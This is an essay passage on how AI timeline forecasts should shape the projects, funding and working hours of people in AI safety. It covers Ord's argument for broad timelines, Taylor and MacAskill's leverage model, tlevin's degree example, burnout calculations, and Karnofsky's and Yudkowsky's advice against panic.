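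Ord's own median is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years.

### Why he thinks the range should be wide

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree about AI timelines. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to assume that those who disagree have worse judgment on the question. Ord points out that among equals this assumption is wrong about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

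His other reason is that most experts' own forecasts each cover a wide range of dates. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

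Forecasters still disagreed in November 2026, though less than before. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast recorded on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Patel's own forecast had also changed. Ord had quoted Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

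Ord's argument from disagreement works best if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests they weren't, since the forecasters who expected slow progress did worst. That is a reason to put more weight on the early years than Ord did, but not to ignore the later ones, because even Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" could leave a large chance that what he forecast won't happen before 2029.

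### Two ways to misuse uncertainty

Ord expects that when some government ministers hear that experts don't know when AI will arrive, they will choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt.

Ord thinks that waiting for clearer evidence amounts to choosing blunt, hurried measures, because by the time that evidence arrives it will be too late for anything else.

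Ord extended the volcano analogy in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. If the eruption comes within a year, the town has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so it needs an evacuation plan. If the eruption is ten years away, earthworks might save the town, but only if someone starts on them. The mayor should therefore plan the evacuation and start the earthworks.

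Individuals can make the minister's mistake too. A researcher who would love to write a book can justify it by telling herself that AI is 15 years away, and one who is tired of his friends can justify seeing less of them by telling himself that it is two years away.

### Hedging or betting

Ord strongly recommends hedging against AI arriving early, but distinguishes this from betting on it. Suppose a community thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will arrive early. Giving half its effort to that case would be hedging, while giving 95% would be betting, and would leave most of its work poorly suited to a world where AI arrives late.

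Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early. He thinks people who already work on AI safety hedge strongly against that possibility and may now be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing, but he comes across many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. Others have the same impression. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who says that much of the AI safety community is now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years.

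Ord was most frustrated by advice that everyone should do only work that could show results within 12 months. He told 80,000 Hours that this rule would keep out someone from another profession who might need a year of study before starting in AI policy. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, hadn't heard anyone give quite such strict advice. Jurkovic's deadline of 6 to 12 months comes close, at least for non-technical people already in the field.

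One reader on the EA Forum accepted broad timelines but argued that the field was not hedging enough against early arrival. The shorter the timelines, the reader wrote, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, so the more effort should go into gaining time. Yet the reader said that far more people work on alignment than on slowing AI down. The reader had also seen many reports on other problems that AI will cause, but almost none that discussed how to solve them if AI came soon.

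Ord and this reader may both be describing the field correctly, because people can talk constantly about 2027 while working on projects that would fail if advanced AI arrived that year. Both also think efforts to halt AI development are neglected, but the reader sees a pause as the best answer to short timelines, while Ord lists an international treaty against superintelligence among the projects that will take years to pay off. Nobody has counted how many hours the field spends preparing for early arrival and how many for late arrival, so both claims are still impressions.

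### If AI arrives in 2035

The world would also be different if transformative AI arrived late. Ord imagines it arriving in 2035, two presidential terms after the one in which he was writing. A bubble may have burst and wiped out today's leading companies. Export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China may have given it 13 years to build its own chip industry. China may have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its best chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may want AI slowed for its own sake. In the interview, he added that governments may by then have taken over the leading projects, which would make a strategy built around persuading companies useless.

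Ord concludes from this that people should be more open to plans that couldn't work today and less keen on plans that depend on who currently runs a particular company or country. He also thinks they should be less willing to compromise their values to please those leaders, and should spend less time following the daily news about which AI company is ahead.

Following that last suggestion does little harm even if AI arrives soon. The METR report of November 2026 changed many people's forecasts, but someone who checked the news once a month would have learned of it within weeks. Few projects can change direction faster than that, although people whose job is to respond to new models are an exception.

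Ord also wants people to avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens soon. He expects some loss of credibility in 2027 anyway, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* as a prediction. Most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. When a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

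Ord says little about one drawback of this advice. Someone who believes that AI will probably arrive in 2027 would have to understate the danger to protect the field's later reputation. She can avoid that by giving the probability instead of the year, which is accurate and leaves her less open to criticism if AI hasn't arrived by 2028.

### The book that might come too late

Ord hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AI might be too close to leave time for a book. He is now very glad he wrote it, since many people who work on those threats tell him it brought them into the field. After writing it, he thought there was no time for another, but he has since changed his mind about how strong that argument is because of a short calculation.

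A book takes about five years to have an effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it. The publisher then takes about a year to print it, and readers need another year or more to act on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had if AI were no concern. If writing the book was clearly the best use of his time before this 20% reduction, it will often still be the best use.

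The result depends heavily on the forecast. In a prominent reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years, and at that probability the book would keep half its value.

The 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 of AI outperforming experts covers only the period to the end of 2027. By then, a book started now would be at most about a year along, with about four years of work left. If the annual risk fell after 2027 to Ord's level of about 4.4%, the book would keep 29–54% of its value. If the risk continued at the 2027 rate, it would keep 1–15%.

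| Forecast | Event | Chance within five years | Value the book keeps | How many times better than a quick project it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI able to take over, and doubling the rate of progress | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| AI Futures Project, risk falls after 2027 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 46–71% | 29–54% | 1.8–3.4 |
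| AI Futures Project, risk stays at the 2027 pace | The same | 85–99% | 1–15% | 7–100 |

The last column compares the book with a project whose benefits are immediate but which would otherwise do as much good per hour. Under most of these assumptions, the book has to be two or three times better, which is demanding but not absurd. Only the assumptions in the bottom row come close to ruling the book out.

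The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasts concern different events. Ord's threshold marks the date by which work must have had its effect. AI might automate AI research before then, and a book could still do good in between. If the gap were two years, a book that takes five years would be too late only if automation came within three. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of automation within two and a half years, so his chance for three years is perhaps 30%, which gives the book about a 70% chance of being in time.

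The gap could also be very short. On LessWrong, one reader of the Forethought essay thought Ord's examples of transformation might come years apart: AI that could take over, AI that had made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that had doubled the rate of technological progress. Another replied that AI capable of the last two would probably speed up the conceptual side of AI research more than a hundredfold, so vastly superhuman AI would soon follow.

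Thresholds don't explain all of the difference between Ord and those who expect AI sooner. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. That level of capability is close to Ord's threshold. On Christiano's figure, the book would lose a third of its value within a year, while the author was still writing the first chapters.

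Ord suspects that many people avoid long projects because they fear feeling foolish if AI overtakes their work, which is a poorer reason than any of these forecasts. He imagines transformative AI arriving three and a half years into his next book, with the manuscript at the printer. He would feel like a "chump", he told 80,000 Hours, but no textbook on rationality recommends choosing a plan to avoid that feeling. People seem to imagine the opposite regret less often. They might reach 2036 with no book, no treaty and no new field because they spent ten years on projects that each made sense for only one year.

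### When a long project still wins

Some long projects do much more good than any quick project because they grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Within about five years of when Ord first had the idea, dozens of people were working on it and related projects. After 17 years more than 10,000 people had joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) summarises the argument by saying that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI arrives first, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

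If a project's impact grows by a fraction *g* each year, and each year there is a chance *h* that AI arrives and ends the project, its expected annual impact keeps rising as long as (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) is greater than 1. On Ord's forecast, *h* is about 4.4%, so growth of 5% a year is enough. On Greenblatt's, spread evenly over five years, *h* is about 13%, so the project needs growth of 15% a year. At the AI Futures Project's 2027 pace, it needs between 46% and 151%. A young movement might manage 46% for a while, but very few organisations more than double every year.

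Giving What We Can also favours Ord's case because it succeeded, whereas anyone choosing a project today has to account for the many that never grow. A similar organisation founded in late 2026 would be 17 years old in 2043, five years after Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI. It would probably have to do most of its good while still small.

Neglect can favour either immediate or long-term work. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety is more valuable today because fewer people work in the field now than will later. Sometimes this matters more than the chance that a longer project will finish too late. If an hour of direct work now is worth three times an hour in five years, a book with ten times the usual impact still comes out ahead on Greenblatt's forecast, but only by a factor of 1.7. But building a new field can be neglected work too. When Allan Dafoe told Ord about ten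 years ago that he wanted to found a field called AI governance, Ord had to ask what the term meant, and governments now compete for the people who joined that field early.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI. This is a large concession to people with short timelines, because it means about half of those with such plans should switch to something else. Given the forecasts of November 2026, probably more than half should switch.

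### Plans for 20 or 50 years

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, made a more extreme case for patience in 2023. He thought that AGI needed new ideas about intelligence and was unlikely to come very soon, but that if it came within five years, everyone would die because nobody would have solved alignment. Many people can do nothing about that outcome, so he suggested they work on things that would help in 20 or 50 years instead of being stressed by it.

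Unusually, Ord's argument gets stronger the more pessimistic one is about the near term, but it holds only if that pessimism is nearly total. If the right work could lower the danger from an early arrival of advanced AI by even a few percentage points, some of the people planning for 2070 might do more good working on that instead. Progress since 2023 has also made an early arrival harder to dismiss.

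Ord's point about funding doesn't depend on either belief. Suppose a hundred funders correctly think that the best fast project is slightly better than the best slow one. If each funds the best project without checking what the others have funded, the fast project gets all the money, even though the hundredth grant achieves very little. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders conclude that there are no good ones. In a field with few donors, one foundation that looked for ten-year projects could help correct this.

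### Leaving work for AI to finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong post from 2025, argues that some slow research is worth doing even for people who are sure AI is coming soon. Humans might need decades to complete a theory of how ideal agents reason and decide. If they don't have that long, they can leave their unfinished work to AI systems that do research much faster. Those systems could then develop an approach that people already partly understand. Without this early work, humans would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

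This would change the book calculation for research. If a project overtaken by AI keeps a tenth of its value because AI can continue it, then on Greenblatt's forecast its expected value rises only from 50% to 55% of its full value. If the chance of being overtaken is 99%, it rises from 1% to about 11%. Handing work over to AI therefore matters most when time is shortest, but at 11% a project is still hard to justify unless the research is exceptionally important.

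The tenth roughly matches the estimate of one sceptical commenter, who thought short timelines made such research about ten times less useful. Distant theory takes time away from testing current models and working on policy. If the theory is wrong, AI systems might pursue the mistake very efficiently. The commenter also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have given years to a theory will welcome a reason to continue.

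Another commenter asked who would tell the AI to continue the work. If the AI companies' leaders don't respect a line of research, they may never spend computing power on it. One reply was that outside researchers could use the same models, as they do today. But that would fail if the companies stopped selling access to their best systems or kept most of their computing power for their own research. Others made the more basic objection that a possibly misaligned AI is a bad choice for finishing alignment research.

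The argument is most convincing for work that AI can't easily speed up. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, which depends on data collected from the same people over decades. A researcher who expects to hand her work over should also organise it differently. She might write down her reasoning as she goes, work out how to tell a good result from a bad one, and put off laborious programming until AI makes it easy.

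### A portfolio of people

Ord favours a division of labour. As Wiblin summarises it, the field makes sure somebody is working on each plausible period, and individuals specialise instead of preparing for every date. Ord thought Greenblatt was right to stay with short-term work, and that it would be a mistake for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to drop his long search for a safer way to build AI. If governments one day want to delay superintelligence, a credible alternative would give them a reason to expect the benefits later without the danger.

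Under Ord's approach, a person's age and position matter as much as her forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. A LessWrong reader found the essay "very heartening" for people who are too young or have too little money to do much if it arrives early. A student could abandon her degree to campaign, but she can do that only once, and she may be more useful to the field if she is well trained in 2034. Ord would also like someone to list the things people would wish they had started if they turned out to have 10 or 15 years, because nobody seems to know what they are.

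Ord insists that none of this means people can slack off. He describes a race against AI in which nobody knows whether the distance is a sprint or a marathon. But for one person on one long project, his calculation gives a fairly exact limit on how hard to work. Suppose an author could finish her five-year book in four years by working much longer hours. The year she gains matters only if AI arrives in that year, so the longer hours make sense if the chance of that is greater than the added chance that she breaks down and never finishes.

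On Ord's forecast, the limit is about 4 percentage points, so almost any serious risk to her health is too much. On Greenblatt's forecast, it is about 13 points. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 pace continued, the limit would be 32 to 60 points, and she could reasonably take a large risk. At that pace, though, she should probably not be writing a book.

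## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives soon

Ord's book calculation depends on how likely AI is to arrive before a project produces results. People who favour sprinting often make a different argument, about leverage. They say work does more good if AI arrives soon, because few others will be ready. On this view a person should work as though time were short even if she thinks it probably isn't.

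Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified the argument when almost everyone expected AI to take decades. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Because nobody knew how hard the problem was, he assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Under this assumption, an extra hour does ten times as much good on a problem that will get 1,000 hours in total as on one that will get 10,000. He also assumed that it is easier to see what would help if AI is close.

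The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would eventually get ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3. By these guesses, an hour aimed at early arrival was worth about three times an hour aimed at late arrival, even though they put late arrival at more than four times as likely.

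Cotton-Barratt's second model gave the opposite answer. It assumed that work attracts more work, so that anyone who adds 1% to the effort so far also adds 1% to all the effort that follows. A given amount of work therefore does more on a problem that has had less. The median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much work, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which puts late work ahead by about half. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and leaned weakly towards doing more for early arrival. The guesses varied so much that replacing one colleague's with another's could change the conclusion.

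A LessWrong thread that Kokotajlo started in 2020, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, includes another reason to think effort counts for more if AI arrives soon. Some people who care about safety already work at the companies that would build transformative AI in that case, whereas a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it if it came later.

### Two ways to improve the future

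Mia Taylor and William MacAskill think the usual argument leaves out half of the calculation. Their reply, a self-described rough research note titled *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), distinguishes two kinds of impact.

Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in that risk multiplied by the value of a future without one. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

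The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula in a footnote. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. If someone's work moves these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the gain is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

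The first part is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and the future would then be worth 0.5. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. Leaving the chance alone and raising the value to 0.51 adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. If the future would be worth 0.1, the same cut in takeover risk adds 0.001. So a person who wants to know when her work on takeover matters most has to consider how good the future would be if takeover were avoided, which the usual argument for sprinting leaves out.

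### What a later arrival would change

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Taylor and MacAskill expect the world to be better prepared if AI arrives later. Progress after automation would probably be slower, partly because designing and making better chips takes longer than improving software. Governments would then have more warning and could use AI systems that people still control to help them decide what to do. There would also have been 8 or 18 more years of science and philosophy. People would be more used to AI tools, which Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect to do more good than harm, despite the misinformation and the greater access to biological weapons.

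But China is more likely to lead if AI arrives later, and they think a Chinese lead is more likely to leave a handful of people in control of everything. The years just before superintelligence may also be unusually dangerous, with a higher risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war. A later arrival means living through more of those years.

Taylor and MacAskill agree with the people they are answering that one person can probably cut the risk of takeover by more if AI arrives early, at least if that person can start now. If AI arrives late, a person's resources have longer to grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. Donors might also be able to hire AI systems as researchers, which is much easier to scale up than hiring people. But governments and other donors would also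 have had those extra years to prepare, leaving less risk for any one person to remove.

Trajectory impact looks different because they think people are more likely to avoid an AI takeover if AI comes late, having put more money and knowledge into preventing one. Slower progress would also give people more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. The best objection is that today's way of building AI may be unusually safe, because models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and its replacement may lack that advantage.

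Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether one person could improve the future more if AI arrives early or late. If it arrives in 2045, that person would understand the problem better by then. But people in AI safety now have friends and former colleagues inside the leading companies, and they might have no access to a later project run by a government or based in China.

### The estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

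To compare the value of the future across the three dates, each author estimated four probabilities. Each probability assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that the world has got past the problems in the rows above it, so the four can be multiplied together.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
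| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product of the four | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Total printed in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

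Extreme concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Good enough values are ones that would lead to a nearly ideal future after enough reflection. The last row covers people who fix their values too early or who can't strike deals with those who want something else. The exercise assumes that almost all value lies in futures close to the best possible one. Taylor and MacAskill say their simplifying assumptions are too strong.

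MacAskill's totals are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he takes seriously the idea that very few people's values would pass the test. This makes no difference to the comparison between dates, which depends only on ratios. For Taylor, the future after a 2035 arrival is worth 0.27 / 0.21, or 1.29 times the future after a 2027 arrival. For MacAskill the ratio is 0.068 / 0.044, which the note gives as 1.54. (Without the rounding, the ratios are 1.31 and 1.56.)

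A person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points if AI arrived in 2027 to do as much good, before accounting for how likely each date is. If she thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035, she would need to cut the risk by only half as much, roughly 0.65 to 0.77 points.

Taylor's printed total for 2045 is wrong. Her four figures multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, and the EA Forum copy of *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* still had the lower number in late August 2026. Correcting the total makes her 2035 future 75% better than her 2045 one, rather than 93% better. Correcting a smaller rounding error in MacAskill's column changes his 58% to 62%, so the two authors are closer than they appeared. The corrections don't change the order of the three dates or the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54, which don't involve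 2045.

The arithmetic matters less than the inputs, which are guesses. Taylor calls several of hers "illegible", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row. They write that 2027 could easily have ranked first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They initially expected the later dates to rank highest, because a very early arrival seemed so chaotic, but ended up unsure. They want readers to keep the general idea of multiplying by the value of the future.

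Most of the increase between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two least certain rows, the bottom two, on values and reflection. They raise Taylor's total by 25% and MacAskill's by 47%, while the first two rows raise them by 4% and 6%. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive without falling under a dictatorship, and who doesn't mind much whether the future is close to ideal, can ignore the bottom two rows. For her, 2035 has almost no advantage, and the usual case for focusing on early arrival is nearly as strong as before.

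### Which date suits which job

The Forethought note gives different advice to different people. It advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to focus on short timelines. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that this group would cut takeover risk by enough extra in 2027 to make up for the less valuable future. If AI is close, the field will be short of people who understand the problem, and there won't be time to train many more.

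Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because few organisations could use the money and new ones take time to build. The note advises them to plan for AI arriving closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests that people who work on the quality of the future plan for 2045, because their work is wasted if AI takes over, and a takeover seems less likely if AI arrives later.

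When Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By December it was about 13 months away. A researcher who already has the right job can use all of that time, but someone who needs six months to find one would lose nearly half of it. The group that should focus on 2027 has therefore probably shrunk during the year, even though AI now looks more likely to arrive by then.

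### Greenblatt's defence of short timelines

In his reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt argued that most people, or at least most of the field's best workers, should focus on short timelines. He thinks work has more leverage if AI arrives soon, and not only because that scenario is neglected. Less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work more precisely. The danger is greater, which he thinks makes most work achieve more. People also think more concretely about things that are close, which he expects to protect them from some biases.

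Greenblatt adds that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late arrival seems less useful if AI comes early. If he is right, focusing on 2027 sacrifices little even if AI arrives later. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree, because work aimed at an early arrival builds a research community that can later turn to other problems, but they warn that some of the work needed for a later arrival has to start now.

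The objection he has most sympathy for is close to theirs. If much of the field's effort should go into improving futures without an AI takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late, then fewer people should focus on short timelines. He doesn't currently accept either premise, but says he is very uncertain. So the two sides would probably give the same advice to an experienced researcher who works on preventing takeover. They differ more about how many people should do other work.

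His point about danger depends on how great the danger is, as he acknowledges. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, which is a reason to concentrate on them. He adds that someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may do better to work on scenarios where AI arrives later, because those are the ones where success is still possible.

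A common model assumes that effort has the most effect when the odds are even and little when the outcome is nearly settled. On the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in 2027 and 85% in 2035, the same effort raises the 2027 chance 1.9 times as much as the 2035 chance, which is above MacAskill's threshold of 1.54. If the chances are 10% and 50%, it raises the 2027 chance about a third as much. On this model, people who are close to despair about 2027 have the least reason to sprint for it, though they are often the most inclined to.

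One reader doubted that work aimed at short timelines does so little harm if AI comes late. The reader wrote that Anthropic and others reason that AI may come soon, conclude that they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and then advance the frontier. Another reader replied that AI companies exist to build AI and would do so whatever their justification. That may be true of the companies, but a belief in short timelines could still affect the choices of their employees and investors.

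tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, turned Greenblatt's arguments into numbers for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The post asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which need not be the moment a particular system arrives. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough split: 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. tlevin then tripled the weight of the first period, to reflect the greater leverage, and cut the weight of the last to a third. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

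The test case is a master's degree in public policy that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective from then until 2036. Decisions after 2036 are left out because the degree no longer matters by then. Under Greenblatt's split without the leverage weights, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the weights, skipping it scores 90 and taking it still scores 63.

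tlevin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question. But the degree loses as soon as early work is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following years, so the threefold figure could be badly exaggerated without changing the answer. The 40% boost is the more doubtful number. A student who expected the degree to double her effectiveness would again do exactly as well by taking it.

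### From leverage to working hours

Leverage is mainly a reason to choose one project over another, not to work longer hours. In tlevin's example, the student who takes a policy job in 2027 does 43% more good than the one who enrols, and both could work the same 35 hours a week. If AI arrives early, a researcher may gain far more by moving from a project that would produce results in 2035 to one that could help in 2027 than by going from 35 hours a week to 60, which at best multiplies her output by 1.7.

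If effort counts for more when AI arrives soon, that can support overwork under some assumptions. Suppose AI will arrive at the end of either 2027 or 2035, with a chance *p* of the earlier date, and that an hour of work is worth *L* times as much if the earlier date is right. An extra hour in 2027 helps in both cases, but the hours a researcher later loses to exhaustion matter only if AI arrives in 2035. Overwork is then worthwhile as long as each extra hour leads to fewer than 1 + *Lp*/(1 − *p*) lost hours after 2027.

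At 60 hours a week instead of 35, she gains about 1,200 hours in 2027. If she burns out for good at the end of that year, she loses eight years of 35-hour weeks, or about 13,400 hours. This gives the highest added risk of burnout that she should accept:

| Chance that AI arrives in 2027 | Early hours worth the same | Early hours worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 13% | 20% |
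| 50% | 18% | 36% |

Leverage matters mostly to people who already think AI is fairly likely to arrive soon. If the chance is 10%, even tripling the value of early work barely changes the limit.

The table also assumes that she lasts until the end of 2027, which she can't know in advance. At 60 hours a week, she needs 28 weeks to produce what she would have produced in a 48-week year at 35. If she breaks down before that point, she will have done less in 2027, the year that was supposed to matter most, than if she had never sprinted. Neglect makes a breakdown more harmful. If few people are ready, her work is more valuable, but few could take over her project at short notice.

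If an hour of work can do three times as much good in 2027, an hour of mistaken work can probably do three times as much harm, with fewer people around to notice and less time to fix it. Anyone who takes seriously Schmied's doubts about whether AI safety work does more good than harm should want their own judgement to be at its best in the years when it matters most.

The case for working to exhaustion is weaker still for people whose work is better suited to AI arriving later. One example is a person who works on the quality of the future, plans for AI to arrive in 2045, and thinks her early hours are worth half as much as her later ones. She has 18 years of work to lose after 2027. Even if she thinks there is a 30% chance of AI arriving in 2027, she should turn down the 60-hour week if it raises her risk of burning out permanently by more than about 5 percentage points.

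## Leaders who ask for seriousness without panic

Few people calculate how much risk to their health an extra hour of work is worth. Many probably take their cue from well-known figures in the field. Of these, Holden Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Valentine and Holly Elmore all accept that the danger from AI could be real and advise readers against panic, but for very different reasons.

### Staying ready when the right action is unclear

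*Call to vigilance* (Karnofsky, 2021) concluded a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, posted it on the EA Forum on 14 September 2021. He felt he couldn't end with a call to action, as writers drawing attention to a neglected problem usually do, because it was often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm.

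He asked readers to be vigilant instead. They should do whatever seemed robustly good, and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act later. They could learn about AI, policy or national security, move their careers in those directions, and get to know other people who cared. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills, so he could find them when he needed someone.

Karnofsky also tried to convey the right mood. He wrote that someone who takes his argument seriously should feel slightly sick and sit down to think, rather than cheer and get started as they might after spotting a billion-dollar business idea. He described his own mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance".

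This advice suited his forecast. He gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. A 10% chance over 15 years is roughly 0.7% a year, so a reader who spent five years retraining ran only about a 3% risk that transformative AI would arrive before they finished. Under Greenblatt's more recent forecast, the same reader would run a 50% risk that AI research would be automated before they finished.

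Karnofsky didn't explain how readers would know when to act, so a cautious person could keep preparing for too long. He didn't make that mistake himself; according to the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he has worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic.

### Dignity at very low odds

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and founded LessWrong. On 1 April 2022 he announced there that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, so people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

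He gave dignity a technical meaning. A project earns one bit of dignity if it doubles the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds raises a 0.1% chance of survival to about 0.2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* explains the purpose of Yudkowsky's proposal. People who believe that nothing they do will make survival likely may lose the will to try. They could change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that there is hope. Yudkowsky proposes that they change their goal to improving the odds, which anyone can try to do, however bad the odds are.

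The measure may be good for morale, but it is a poor guide to how hard to work. In the two examples above, one bit adds a tenth of a percentage point in the first and nearly 17 points in the second. On the S-shaped curve Yudkowsky had in mind, the same effort adds about 25 times as much to the chance of survival at 50% as at 1%. He took this into account in his own life. He had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and had knowingly borrowed against his future and burned himself out to some degree. He didn't regret it, but he was now taking some time partly off.

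He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because other people would then associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. Anyone who had to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend. He also told them not to pretend that everything was fine, and not to back a hopeless scheme because they thought everyone was doomed otherwise. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because some people had kept facing reality and were ready when something unexpectedly went right.

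Yudkowsky's post drew more than 500 comments. One reader said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping. Another said it had helped convince them to start working on alignment. The commenter AI_WAIFU replied that, whatever the odds, aiming for dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* granted Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument but found his framing demotivating and depressing. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game.

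Publishing the post on April Fool's Day made things worse, because a leader who wants people to face bad news calmly shouldn't make them guess whether he means it. In the last part of the post, Yudkowsky pretended that it was all a joke, partly to leave a way out for people who couldn't bear the message. A later comment, which he endorsed, explained that only the title and that last part were jokes.

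Salamon's essay on emergencies, published that July, was partly a response to the mood of those months. MIRI didn't give up, and in its 2024 strategy update it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

### Calming the body before acting

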